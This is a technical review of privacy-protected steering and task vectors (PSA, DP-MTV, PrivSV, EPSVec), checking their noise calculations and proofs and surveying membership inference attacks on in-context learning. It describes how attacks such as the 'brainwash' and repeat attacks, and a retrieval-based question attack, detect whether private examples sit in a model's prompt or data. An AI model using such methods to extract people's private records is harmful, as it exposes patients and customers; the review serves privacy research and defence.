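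The results without noise are also hard to explain, because the canary is only one record in about a thousand. Suppose the first target has one fixed probability of appearing when it is in the data and another when it isn't. To produce the error rates for unprotected Llama-2 with a threshold of 40, those probabilities would have to be about 51% and 32%, so one record would have more than doubled the odds of the word. The whole steering vector that Panickssery and colleagues made for corrigibility multiplied the odds of the desired answers by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the canary would have 60% of that vector's effect. The comparison is between different models and behaviours, and a canary's influence may be concentrated on its own word, but one record in an average of about a thousand should have a far smaller effect.

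The difficulty of the third step for the model depends heavily on the prompt, which Goel and colleagues describe only as containing the anchor. If the prompt also listed both targets as possible answers, the model would only have to choose between them, and a small push might decide a nearly even choice. If it contained only the anchor, the model would have to produce an invented word like "Vastraa" without having seen it.

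Goel and colleagues do not explain the thresholds of 40 and 70 either. If they chose them after seeing the same 1,000 trials, the attack would probably make more errors on new ones. The public code does not resolve any of this. It is in the repository *iclr2025-psa* from UKPLab, the laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt where some of the PSA team work. The instructions cover the accuracy experiments but not the attack, and describe the code as a condensed version of the original.

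The attack therefore gives some reason to worry about steering vectors without noise, but its error rates do not reliably measure how much those vectors leak. Repeating the attack with new noise in every trial, a published prompt and thresholds fixed in advance would take little compute, since making the vectors requires only about a thousand pairs of short runs.

### From steering vectors to task vectors

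The canary test concerns contrastive steering vectors. There appears to be no published membership attack on a many-shot task vector. Ngong and colleagues say MTV's vectors are vulnerable to reconstruction and membership inference, but they don't attack one, and the attacks they cite are on examples in ordinary prompts. *Genesis Steering* uses membership scores for a different purpose, to pick examples that were probably in the model's own fine-tuning data, because those may make better steering vectors.

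PSA's results would not apply directly to MTV even if they were reliable. In MTV, one pass out of 100 has ten times the weight of one record out of 1,000, and the vector has 131,072 numbers instead of 20,480. Both differences favour the attacker. MTV also stores the mean activation, while PSA's subtraction removes whatever the two completions have in common, which could include a patient's name in the question.

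Other differences favour the clinic. In MTV, a canary would share its forward pass with several other demonstrations and a query, and the head mask would then discard some of the averages. Someone who sees only the model's answers might detect nothing, but someone with the full vector could apply the tests for averages directly.

### Attacks on examples in the prompt

The evidence is much better for demonstrations that stay in the prompt. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, tested four attacks that use only the model's text:

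- The gap attack assumes that an example is in the prompt if the model classifies it correctly.
- The inquiry attack asks the model whether it has seen the example before.
- The repeat attack gives the model the first three words and measures how closely its continuation matches the rest.
- The brainwash attack keeps presenting the example with a wrong label until the model accepts that label. If this takes many attempts, the correct label was probably in the prompt.

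They ran each attack 500 times on classification prompts, each time testing one example from the prompt and one from outside it. With a single demonstration in the prompt, the brainwash attack was right more than 97% of the time for LLaMA on two of the three datasets. Asking directly worked surprisingly well on LLaMA, with 87.5% accuracy on news articles, but was close to guessing on GPT-3.5. Later versions of GPT-3.5 were not consistently safer, as some attacks became less effective and others more effective.

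The repeat and brainwash attacks became weaker as Wen and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to six. Examples in the middle were generally the hardest to detect, probably because models attend less to the middle of a long prompt. For example, with six demonstrations in GPT-3.5's prompt, one attack was right 63.8% of the time about the first demonstration and 60.8% about the third.

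These results make the canary attack on unprotected vectors look even stranger. Its accuracy of 97% for one record among a thousand is about the same as for the only demonstration in a LLaMA prompt, even though the canary, unlike the demonstration, is not in the model's prompt. The models and tests differ, but dilution had a clear effect with just six demonstrations.

Detection is easier when the service chooses demonstrations to match each question. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, attack a service that retrieves the most similar stored document, with a question and answer about it, and puts them in the prompt. The attacker sends the beginning of a document, followed by a question that the beginning does not answer. If the full document is in the service's collection, retrieval is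 likely to find it, and the model can then answer the question. The attacker repeats this with increasingly long beginnings and gives the most weight to correct answers from the shortest ones.

On news articles with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, this attack found 26.5% of the stored documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, and 61.9% while wrongly flagging 10%. The attacker had only a paraphrase of each document. Most attacks were less effective on a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model. All the tests put just one demonstration in the prompt.

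Retrieval makes the attack possible because asking about a document brings that document into the prompt. If the service picked its one demonstration at random from a collection of 11,000, as in the news test, a given document would appear in the prompt about once in 11,000 questions. A task vector lies between these cases. Every example influences every answer, but only slightly, and the attacker cannot increase an example's influence by asking about it.

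Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a defence that resembles averaging. The service retrieves several examples and puts them in separate prompts, so only one prompt contains the document in question. It then collects the most frequent words from the answers and asks the model for a final answer from those words. In most cases, this reduced the share of stored documents that the attacker could find at a low false positive rate, by up to a factor of five. The attack still worked to some extent, and the defence has no formal guarantee. Adding noise could provide one, but every new question would add to the privacy loss.

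## Adding noise to many-shot task vectors

In March 2026, Ngong and colleagues presented Differentially Private Multimodal Task Vectors (DP-MTV), a version of MTV that needs to add noise only once, however many questions users ask afterwards. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it kept most of MTV's gain on VizWiz, even though the noise vector was at least thirteen times as long as the average it was added to, so it is hard to tell what the model was still getting from the examples. The $\varepsilon$ stated in the privacy guarantee is also about half what it should be, and the proof for the version that needs no public data has a gap.

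### How DP-MTV makes a vector

For questions about photographs, the method has five steps:

1. Divide the private examples into $m$ chunks, with each example in only one chunk. A chunk contains eight demonstrations and a ninth example that supplies the query. The main experiments use 100 chunks, or 900 examples.
2. Run the model once on each chunk and record the output of every attention head at the last token. Treat the 32 heads of a layer as one vector with 4,096 numbers, and clip it to a length of $C$.
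3. Average the clipped activations over the chunks and add independent, normally distributed noise to each of the 131,072 numbers.
4. Search for a head mask that works well with the noisy average, using public examples if there are any.
5. Insert the noisy average into the chosen heads for every new question, as in MTV.

After clipping, each of the 32 layers contributes a vector no longer than $C$, so a whole chunk has a length of at most $\sqrt{32}\,C$. From this, Ngong and colleagues derive a sensitivity of

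$$\Delta = \frac{\sqrt{32}\, C}{m},$$

which is 0.057 for $C = 1$ and $m = 100$.

They point out that clipping each head to $C$ separately would make the sensitivity $\sqrt{32}$ times as large, and count this as an advantage of clipping by layer. But separate clipping would also allow the average itself to be $\sqrt{32}$ times as long. If $\sigma = k\Delta$ is the noise per number and the vector has $d$ numbers, the length of the noise divided by the greatest possible length of the average is

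$$\frac{\sigma \sqrt{d}}{m \Delta} = \frac{k \sqrt{d}}{m}.$$

This ratio depends on the number of chunks, the size of the vector, and $k$ (which follows from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$), but not on $C$ or how the heads are grouped. However, clipping by layer lets a head with a large output stay large relative to the other heads in its layer.

On VizWiz, accuracy was highest with $C = 1$ and fell gradually at higher values. If most activations are longer than $C$, raising $C$ lengthens the average and the noise by the same factor, so $C$ mainly controls the size of the vector the model receives. Tuning $C$ on private examples can also reveal information about them, so the privacy guarantee has to account for the tuning.

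### Noise and signal

For $C = 1$, $m = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives

$$\sigma = \frac{0.057 \sqrt{2 \ln 125{,}000}}{1} \approx 0.27.$$

Over 131,072 numbers, the noise has a total length of about 99, while the clean average cannot be longer than 5.66.

The software uses somewhat less noise than this, because it relies on the analytic Gaussian mechanism. Balle and Wang (2018) introduced it in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, where they replaced the classical formula with an exact condition. If $r = \Delta / \sigma$ is the sensitivity divided by the noise per number, the smallest $\delta$ that the noise can guarantee for a given $\varepsilon$ is

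$$\delta_{\min} = \Phi\left( \tfrac{r}{2} - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{r} \right) - e^{\varepsilon}\, \Phi\left( -\tfrac{r}{2} - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{r} \right),$$

with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution. A computer can find the smallest $\sigma$ that keeps this at or below the chosen $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 0.21, which reduces the variance of the noise by about 40%. Solving the condition for the five values of $\varepsilon$ in the DP-MTV experiments gives these figures:

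| $\varepsilon$ | Noise per number | Total length of noise | Noise relative to longest possible average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.74 | 630 | 111 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 144 | 25 times |
| 1 | 0.21 | 76 | 13.5 times |
| 2 | 0.11 | 41 | 7 times |
| 5 | 0.05 | 18 | 3 times |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise turns the vector at least 86 degrees away from the clean average, so the two are almost perpendicular. The corresponding angle for PSA is 52 degrees.

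The noise may be less harmful to the model than its total length suggests. That length is large because the noise adds up over 131,072 independent directions, but along any single direction its standard deviation is only 0.21, or 0.27 with the classical formula. The clean average can have a length of up to 5.66, which is 27 times the standard deviation of 0.21, so someone who knew its direction could easily detect it. Within a single layer, the average can be nearly five times as long as the noise's standard deviation. In a typical head the two are about equal, so a model could recover the signal only by combining many heads.

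The same arithmetic shows why the noise can hide individual examples but leave the task visible. By the paper's bound, one example moves the average by at most 0.057, far less than the noise in any direction. The component shared by all the chunks can be a hundred times larger.

### Results on eight datasets

Ngong and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, VILA and Idefics2 on five sets of questions about images and three classification datasets, with three random seeds each. The best-documented result is for Qwen-VL on VizWiz, with public examples for the head search:

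| | Accuracy on VizWiz (%) |
|---|---:|
| No demonstrations | 35.4 |
| DP-MTV, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 50.4 |
| MTV without noise | 54.6 |

They describe this as retaining 92% of MTV's performance, but by that measure the model with no vector retains 65%. Comparing the gains over that model is more informative. The vector added 15.0 points with noise and 19.2 without, so DP-MTV kept 78% of the improvement. Accuracy rose further with larger $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ it approached MTV's.

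MTV without noise helped Qwen-VL much less on the other sets of questions. It improved accuracy by 1.7 points on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, and by about as little on OK-VQA. On TextVQA, Qwen-VL did worse with MTV than with no demonstrations, and DP-MTV did about as badly as MTV. VILA gained more from MTV on some of the same datasets, improving by 12.3 points on OK-VQA and 4.3 on TextVQA. Ngong and colleagues conclude that DP-MTV works best where MTV greatly improves on the model without demonstrations. They recommend measuring that improvement on non-private data before making a private vector.

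The recommendation is sensible, but it excludes some of the applications that most need privacy. Idefics2 scored 59.0% on VizWiz with DP-MTV and 56.5% with MTV, but DP-MTV failed on both medical datasets, VQA-RAD and PathVQA. With Qwen-VL, even a perfectly protected vector could add little on VQA-RAD. The skin clinic in the earlier example would therefore have little reason to expect a benefit from these models.

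A small clinic would also have a noisier vector. Its 400 photographs make only 44 chunks of nine, and the noise would be about 31 times as long as the longest possible average. Splitting them into threes would make 133 chunks and reduce the ratio to ten. This might not reduce accuracy, since DP-MTV scored 51.1% on VizWiz with two demonstrations per chunk, 52.0% with eight and 50.6% with 16.

### Variation between seeds

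Some of the results vary greatly from one seed to the next. Ngong and colleagues also changed the number of chunks for Qwen-VL on VizWiz at $\varepsilon = 1$. In the table, the ratio comes from the exact noise condition, and the last column is their reported spread across seeds.

| Chunks | Noise relative to longest possible average | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 27 times | 49.8 | 8.6 |
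| 100 | 13.5 times | 49.1 | 10.3 |
| 500 | 2.7 times | 50.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 times | 48.7 | 5.9 |

If the spread is a standard deviation, three seeds with a spread of 10.3 points give a 95% confidence interval of about 26 points in either direction, which includes the accuracy of both MTV and the model with no vector. The comparison of chunk sizes includes the same settings, 100 chunks with eight demonstrations each, and there the accuracy is 52.0% with a spread of only 1.2 points.

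The average gain is more certain than any one of these measurements. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 52.0% across the four numbers of chunks and three chunk sizes, well above 35.4%. But the difference between DP-MTV and MTV is about four points, too small to measure with this much variation. The version that chooses its heads on private examples was less reliable with few chunks. It scored 42.3% with 50 chunks, with a spread of 14.0 points, and about 47% with 500 or 1,000. Ngong and colleagues say that this version usually needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1 to work consistently, and VILA needs more on some datasets.

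### What the noisy vector contributes

They take the stable accuracy as evidence that DP-MTV is robust to its settings, but it is also puzzling. Accuracy did not change between 50 and 1,000 chunks, even though the increase makes the noise twenty times smaller and the average more precise. A model that relied on the average should have improved.

This also conflicts with the effect of $\varepsilon$. With 100 chunks and $\varepsilon = 5$, the noise per number is 0.05, and accuracy is close to MTV's. With 1,000 chunks and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is lower, at 0.02, yet accuracy is only 48.7%. More chunks and a larger $\varepsilon$ both affect the model by reducing the noise, so the less noisy vector should have done at least as well. The spread over seeds may explain this, but the reported benefit of a larger $\varepsilon$ is uncertain until someone repeats these runs with more seeds.

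One possibility is that the model does pick up the signal. It would have to respond mainly to the few directions that matter for the task, where the earlier calculation shows the signal can be clear. The head search for VizWiz gives this some support. VizWiz was designed partly around unanswerable questions, but according to the appendix, the search's public examples came from VQAv2, which was not. Anything the model learned about when to answer "unanswerable" would have to come from the vector or the prompt's instructions.

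The head mask could also explain much of the accuracy. DP-MTV adds the noise before it searches for heads, so it tests every mask on the actual noisy vector. The search can therefore drop heads where this particular noise does harm and keep heads where it happens to help. This is legitimate, and it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if the search uses public examples, but part of the gain would then come from using labelled examples to fit the mask to the particular noise drawn.

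Finally, accuracy might improve simply because the vector replaces what some heads normally contribute. On VizWiz, a change in answer style alone can raise the score. *VizWiz VQA*, a published copy of the dataset, includes a question about a laptop screen for which all ten reference answers are "unanswerable". For another item, three people answered "unanswerable", three answered "windows 7", and the others gave answers such as "dell". The usual scoring rule gives full or nearly full credit for an answer that three of the ten people gave. Replacing the heads' contributions could therefore improve Qwen-VL's accuracy by making it answer "unanswerable" more often, even if the vector carried no information about the task.

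MTV lacks a control that replaces the averages with random numbers, and DP-MTV comes close to one. Its results could mean that the model is using a faint signal in the vector, or that the vector's contents hardly matter. Rerunning the head search with pure noise of the same length would distinguish between these explanations.

Another useful control is a vector of zeros. Balle and Wang show that post-processing can often bring a noisy result closer to the true one at no cost in privacy. If the clean values are normally distributed around zero with variance $w^2$, the best estimate multiplies every noisy value by

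$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

For the longest possible average at $\varepsilon = 1$, $w^2$ is $32 / 131{,}072 \approx 0.00024$ and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.045, so the factor is 0.005. Without more information about which directions matter, the best estimate of the clean average is therefore almost zero. A vector of zeros is much closer to the clean average than the noisy vector is, and it uses no private examples. If the zero vector reached 50% on VizWiz with a mask from public data, the private examples would be unnecessary.

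If the signal does matter, DP-MTV could preserve more of it by making the vector smaller before adding noise. In STV, Ma and colleagues insert values into only 64 of the 1,024 heads. If DP-MTV first used public data to choose 64 heads, the vector would have 8,192 numbers and the noise would be four times shorter relative to the longest possible average. DP-MTV could also use public prompts to find, say, 100 directions in which activations for similar tasks vary. Keeping only those directions would reduce the length of the noise from 76 to about 2, but it would discard any part of the signal outside them.

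### Better results with noise than without

DP-MTV's most surprising result is on Flowers, where the model compares a photograph with two labelled ones. Qwen-VL scored 96.2% with the noisy vector and 76.8% with the clean one. The clean run does not seem to have failed, since its score is close to the 78.1% that Huang and colleagues measured for MTV. The noisy score is higher than all four of their MTV results on Flowers, the best of which was 89.8% with a different model.

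Ngong and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to a weak baseline, since vision-language models often do badly at classification without further training. A weak baseline leaves room for improvement, but it does not explain why adding noise would help. They also suggest that clipping limits the effect of extreme activations and that noise can act as smoothing.

The smoothing explanation is doubtful. In the work cited for it, noise has a smoothing effect because it is drawn again at every training step, or for each of many copies of an input whose predictions are then combined. DP-MTV draws its noise once and gives the model the same vector for every question, so the noise cannot average out.

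Clipping is a better candidate, and it would be easy to test by clipping the activations without adding noise. Goel and colleagues include this comparison for PSA but not for DP-MTV. A clipped average may be much shorter than the activations it replaces, so the relevant heads might contribute almost nothing but noise. If some of those heads were interfering with the comparison of photographs, replacing their activations would help.

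### Replacing an example doubles the sensitivity

The formal guarantee does not depend on why the model works. It depends on the sensitivity, and here the proof understates how far one example can move the average. Ngong and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in a single record, and their proof considers a change to one example in one chunk. At worst, the change reverses the chunk's clipped activation, which moves the average by

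$$\frac{2\sqrt{32}\,C}{m} \approx 0.113,$$

twice the stated sensitivity.

The smaller figure would be correct if neighbouring datasets differed by a whole chunk, with zeros in place of the missing one. It doesn't hold when only one of a chunk's nine examples is removed, because the model would still produce an activation from the other eight, and that activation could be quite different from the original. In practice, two activations from the same model and task are unlikely to be opposites, but a guarantee has to cover that case unless someone can rule it out.

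The noise calculated for $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 2.2$ under the exact condition with the doubled sensitivity. DP-MTV would need noise of 0.42 per number to reach $\varepsilon = 1$. This would probably not hurt accuracy on VizWiz much, since halving the number of chunks also doubles the noise, and doing so made no clear difference there.

Protection is still strong after the correction. Suppose an attacker has the full vector, knows every example but one, and has narrowed that one down to two equally likely possibilities. Under the paper's sensitivity, the best attacker is right 55% of the time. Under the corrected sensitivity, an attacker is right at most $\Phi(0.113 / (2 \times 0.21))$, or about 61%, of the time. The allowance for failure, $\delta = 10^{-5}$, is also well below 1 in 900.

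If the service picks its 900 examples at random from a larger collection and keeps the selection secret, the guarantee improves, because any given example may not have been in the vector at all. For a sampling fraction $q$, a standard theorem gives

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right).$$

The VizWiz training set has 20,523 examples, so $q$ is about 0.044, and an $\varepsilon$ of 2.2 falls to 0.3. VQA-RAD has only 1,793 examples, so the same $\varepsilon$ falls to about 1.6. Ngong and colleagues do not claim this improvement. A service could instead use all the VizWiz examples, which would make 2,280 chunks. At the paper's sensitivity, the noise vector would then be shorter than the longest possible average vector.

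Ngong and colleagues write that each individual's data appears exactly once, but the algorithm only ensures that each example does. The data of someone who contributed five photographs could appear in five chunks, unless the service puts all five photographs in the same chunk.

### Choosing heads on private examples

These calculations cover the version of DP-MTV with a public head search. A service without suitable public examples has to find the mask on private ones, and Ngong and colleagues propose the following procedure:

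1. Run MTV's head search on the private examples, with the noisy average as the inserted values.
2. Draw 2,000 masks from the resulting probabilities and keep the 12 that occur most often.
3. Test each of the 12 on 100 private examples. Limit the loss on each example to 1, and add up the losses.
4. Add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each total, and use the mask with the lowest result.

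Ngong and colleagues state in their third theorem that if the average has a guarantee of $(\varepsilon_{\text{tv}}, \delta)$ and the choice of a mask has one of $(\varepsilon_{\text{sel}}, 0)$, the two together satisfy $(\varepsilon_{\text{tv}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sel}}, \delta)$. But the noise added when choosing a mask protects only the choice among the 12 candidates, which come from a search on private examples without any noise.

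Suppose a mask is among the candidates if and only if a particular patient's record is in the data. If the service publishes that mask, anyone who knows this can be sure the record was there. Gumbel noise does not prevent this, because a mask that is not on the candidate list can never be selected. Since the mask can be published with one dataset but never with its neighbour, no guarantee with $\delta = 0$ is possible, whatever the value of $\varepsilon_{\text{sel}}$.

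The proof relies on Durfee and Rogers (2019), who address this very problem in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*. Their method finds the most common items in a dataset, such as the most popular articles on a website, without a list of all possible items. It takes the $\bar k$ items with the highest counts, adds Gumbel noise to the counts, and reports only items that exceed a noisy threshold. Before the noise, the threshold is at most

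$$h_{(\bar k + 1)} + 1 + \frac{\ln(\bar k / \delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $h_{(\bar k + 1)}$ is the highest count that did not make the list. One person can change each count by at most 1, so only items very close to the cut-off can enter or leave the list. The threshold makes it very unlikely that the method will report any of these. Durfee and Rogers state that a list which depends on the data makes a guarantee with $\delta = 0$ impossible.

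DP-MTV has no such threshold, and adding one would not be enough. It counts how often each mask occurs among 2,000 random draws, and one private example could change these counts by much more than 1. The head search repeatedly adjusts its probabilities, so an example can affect every later probability. A valid proof would require limiting that influence, perhaps by clipping each adjustment and adding noise to it.

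Ranking the masks by frequency may not work well either. If just 100 of the 1,024 heads still have a 10% chance of taking their less likely value, 2,000 draws will probably not contain the same mask twice. All the masks would then tie, and the choice of 12 would be arbitrary. The ranking is useful only if the search has made almost every head's value nearly certain.

The privacy loss from choosing among the 12 can also be twice the stated $\varepsilon_{\text{sel}}$. Durfee and Rogers prove that Gumbel noise of this size gives $2\varepsilon$ in general, and $\varepsilon$ when adding a record can only move all the scores in the same direction. Adding an example to the test set meets that condition, since every mask's total loss rises or stays the same, but replacing an example doesn't, because the new one may raise one mask's loss and lower another's.

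Despite this gap in the proof, the private version may not leak in practice. One example among hundreds may have little influence on the search, and nobody has published an attack. The simplest repair would be to obtain the 12 candidates without the private examples, using public data, other tasks or random selection. The noisy choice would then have a valid guarantee, with the factor of two for replacing an example. Masks borrowed from other tasks might be good enough, since VILA's mask from VizWiz worked reasonably well on OK-VQA.

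### Missing tests of the protection

Ngong and colleagues do not test DP-MTV against an attack. A canary test would be useful despite the method's formal guarantee, because the code may not meet the proof's assumptions. If every trial uses fresh noise and the mask comes from public data, an attacker choosing between two possible records should be right at most 61% of the time at the nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1. A rate significantly above 61% would reveal a mistake in the code.

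DP-MTV appears to have no revised version, published reply or independent replication as of December 2026. *Bodhi VLM* (2026) cites DP-MTV's accuracy on VizWiz without rerunning the experiment, and proposes a tool that checks whether the noise in a vision model's features matches a declared privacy budget. The tool might catch noise that is missing or too small for the stated settings, but it would miss a sensitivity that is wrong by a factor of two if the declared budget relied on the same mistake.

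## Other ways to keep the examples private

DP-MTV suits an organisation that runs its own vision-language model and lets outsiders ask it questions. A hospital that must send its vector to another company faces a different problem, and so does a bank that wants to use a commercial model whose activations it cannot access. The alternatives differ in who sees the real examples, what the noise protects, and whether each new answer adds to the privacy loss.

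### Sending a vector to an outside provider

PrivSV, which Yang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is for a data owner who does not trust the recipient of the vector. In their example, a hospital makes a steering vector from patient records on its own computers and sends it to a service provider, which adds it to its model's activations. The hospital has to add noise to the vector before sending it, an arrangement called local differential privacy.

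The paper's first figure illustrates what could go wrong with a hypothetical exchange. Someone tells a steered model that Bob has hypertension, and the model replies that Bob is 65 and also has a history of diabetes. Yang and colleagues never extracted a patient's record from a steering vector.

The method has five steps:

1. Make an ordinary steering vector by joining the mean differences from layers 15 to 20. For Mistral 7B this gives 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 numbers.
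2. Compress it to 64 numbers with a small neural network, the encoder.
3. Add noise in a random direction. Its length is also random and averages $64/\varepsilon$.
4. Expand the result to the original size with a second network, the decoder.
5. Blend it with a reference vector that contains no private data.

Compression reduces the noise, because the average length of this kind of noise is the number of dimensions divided by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the average length is 32 for the compressed vector and would be 12,288 for the full one.

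Yang and colleagues train the encoder and decoder by adding the decoded vector to a model, measuring the model's errors on labelled public examples, and adjusting both networks to reduce them. They take the public examples from Wikipedia but don't explain how they turned its articles into labelled examples of behaviours such as refusal. For the reference vector, a model such as GPT-4 writes questions in the same format as the real ones. A real question might begin with a named 38-year-old PhD candidate introducing himself, while the synthetic version only asks whether an AI should support a user's belief that conflicts with well-known facts.

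The table gives accuracy in percent at $\varepsilon = 2$ for three of the 14 combinations of model and behaviour, then the averages over all seven behaviours.

| | Refusal, Mistral | Sycophancy, Mistral | Hallucination, Qwen2.5 | Average, Mistral | Average, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 70.1 | 70.3 | 32.4 | 59.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 83.8 | 74.6 | 32.8 | 74.7 | 55.6 |
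| Noise on the full vector | 52.1 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| PSA | 47.7 | 63.5 | 35.8 | 59.6 | 52.0 |
| PrivSV | 97.9 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| PrivSV without noise | 96.7 | 75.6 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 85.1 |

PrivSV does far better than PSA, and on Qwen2.5 it beats the unprotected steering vector by 31 points. Noise and compression can only remove information about the patients, so the extra accuracy must come from elsewhere, most likely the labelled public examples, which PSA and the unprotected vector don't use. But training does not always help. On sycophancy, Mistral did almost 15 points worse with PrivSV than with no steering.

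The decoder may even have learned to produce a useful vector from almost any input. When Yang and colleagues compressed Mistral's coordination vector to four numbers, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.8% for 64 numbers. For survival instinct, four numbers gave 82.7% and 64 gave 83.9%. The 83.9% comes from the paper's main results, because its comparison of sizes lists the refusal score, 97.9%, instead. Giving the decoder pure noise, or a vector from an unrelated dataset, would show how much the private records contribute.

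In free text, PrivSV has little advantage over PSA. GPT-4 scored PrivSV's answers 7.99 for refusal and 4.91 for corrigibility, compared with 7.92 and 4.92 for PSA's.

### The blending formula

If $X'$ is the decoded noisy vector and $X_r$ the reference vector, the provider receives

$$X_f = \alpha X' + (1 - \alpha) X_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m\varepsilon^4}{m\varepsilon^4 + m'^2 + m'},$$

where $m$ is the original number of dimensions and $m'$ the compressed number. With $m = 24{,}576$, $m' = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, $\alpha$ is 0.99. The formula therefore gives the noisy vector 99% of the weight, although the purpose of blending is to correct its errors.

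The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, makes this harder to understand. Mistral scored 85.4% on refusal with no blending, 97.9% when the reference vector had 1% of the weight, and 95.9% when it had 80%. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the 80% version scored 77.7% on Mistral and 86.0% on Qwen2.5, not far below the full method.

One possible explanation is that the reference vector is much longer than the noisy one. It consists of whole activations in the published formula, not differences between activations, so 1% of it could have a large effect. But at 80% it would make up nearly all of the blend, and the model would hardly need the private records. Yang and colleagues don't report results for the reference vector alone.

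The formula they call optimal is optimal only for an error measure they chose themselves. One part of that measure, $(m'^2 + m')/\varepsilon^2$, is the mean squared length of the noise. The other part, $m\varepsilon^2$, represents the information that the reference vector lacks. They chose $m\varepsilon^2$ because they expected the error to grow with $m$ and $\varepsilon$, and did not fit it to any measurements.

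### What ε = 2 means for PrivSV

Under PSA's guarantee, at a total $\varepsilon$ of 2, replacing any one record multiplies the probability of a result by at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, apart from $\delta$. PrivSV uses a metric guarantee, whose strength depends on the distance between the two vectors $X$ and $Y$ that an observer is trying to tell apart:

$$P(M(X) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon \|X - Y\|_2}\, P(M(Y) \in O).$$

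At $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor is 1.2 for vectors 0.1 apart, 7.4 for vectors 1 apart, and about 22,000 for vectors 5 apart. PrivSV doesn't clip its vectors, so there is no maximum distance and no single factor to compare with PSA's. The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on the scale of the activations, because multiplying every vector by ten multiplies every distance by ten.

The guarantee could be stronger than PSA's when the vector is made from thousands of patients' records, because each patient's record barely changes the mean, but it could be very weak when a hospital makes the vector from a single patient's records.

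The privacy analysis also uses the wrong distance. Yang and colleagues state the guarantee for the original vectors but add the noise to the 64 compressed numbers, so the guarantee holds for distances between the compressed vectors. The encoder can push these further apart, and training encourages this because it reduces the effect of the noise. The paper describes no limit on how far apart they can get. Training also uses the private vectors repeatedly. The method section allows for a total privacy loss of up to $k\varepsilon$ after $k$ rounds of training, but the privacy analysis counts only $\varepsilon$, and the paper does not give $k$.

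Yang and colleagues also adapted the canary attack from PSA to test whether an attacker can tell if a vector came from data with a planted record. Against PrivSV on Qwen2.5, the attack had 29% false positives and 18% false negatives. If data with and without the planted record are equally common, the attacker is right 76.5% of the time, compared with 85% when PrivSV adds no noise. Against PSA, by the figures they repeat, the attacker is right 70.5% of the time. They conclude that PrivSV protects better because its empirical $\varepsilon$ is 1.0 and PSA's is 1.6. The 1.0 uses only one of the two logarithms in the formula. The other is $\ln(0.71/0.18) \approx 1.4$, which is still below PSA's value. A high false positive rate makes an accusation against a particular person less convincing, but the attacker makes fewer mistakes overall against PrivSV than against PSA.

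### Synthetic text that resembles a private collection

Sometimes an organisation needs to share text, such as customer reviews, so that others can study it or train software on it. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVEC*, use a noisy steering vector to make a model write new text that resembles a private collection. For positive film reviews, their method works as follows:

1. Ask a model for positive reviews without showing it any real ones. Match each private review to the most similar result, add noise to the number of matches, and keep the two synthetic reviews with the highest counts. This step uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$.
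2. Put those two in a prompt and generate 500 imitations to pair with 500 real reviews.
3. Average each review's activations over all its tokens, subtract the imitation's average from the real one's, and clip the difference to a length of 5.5. Average the 500 differences, add Gaussian noise, and rescale the result to a length of 1.
4. Add 1.4 times this vector at every token while the model writes new reviews.

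EPSVec uses a separate vector for each of four layers. Replacing one review can change a layer's average by up to $2 \times 5.5 / 500 = 0.022$, and the proof includes the factor of two that is missing from DP-MTV's. The noise is also much smaller relative to the average than in DP-MTV, because EPSVec averages 500 records instead of 100 chunks and adds noise to 16,384 numbers instead of 131,072. If the four layers count as a single release with $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has a length of about 3.9, while the clean average can be up to 5.5 long. In DP-MTV, the noise is at least three times as long as the average even at $\varepsilon = 5$.

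Sampling further reduces the noise needed. If the 500 reviews are a secret random selection from 12,500, a vector with an $\varepsilon$ of 6 for the selected reviews has an $\varepsilon$ of 2.8 for the whole collection.

To measure the result, Banayeeanzade and colleagues use MAUVE, a score for how closely one collection of text resembles another. They also train a classifier on the synthetic reviews and test it on real ones. These are the results for film reviews from IMDb, in percent:

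| Source of the text | $\varepsilon$ | MAUVE | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 0 | 19.2 | 83.2 |
| Two chosen synthetic examples in prompt | 0.1 | 28.6 | 86.3 |
| The same, with the vector | 3 | 67.8 | 84.7 |
| The same, with the vector | 5 | 72.3 | 84.3 |
| Two real examples in prompt | No protection | 61.3 | 87.4 |
| Real reviews | No protection | 89.3 | 90.7 |

The vector makes the text much more like the real collection but slightly less useful for training the classifier. MAUVE scores depend heavily on the metric's settings, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

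The strongest rival method adds noise as it chooses each token. At $\varepsilon = 5$ it scored only 14.9% on IMDb, but on Yelp, with 560,000 reviews, it scored 69.8% to EPSVec's 62.9% and produced a better classifier. On the three smaller datasets it ran out of privacy budget before writing the required 2,000 texts. EPSVec can write any number of texts of any length, because generating them doesn't use the private data again.

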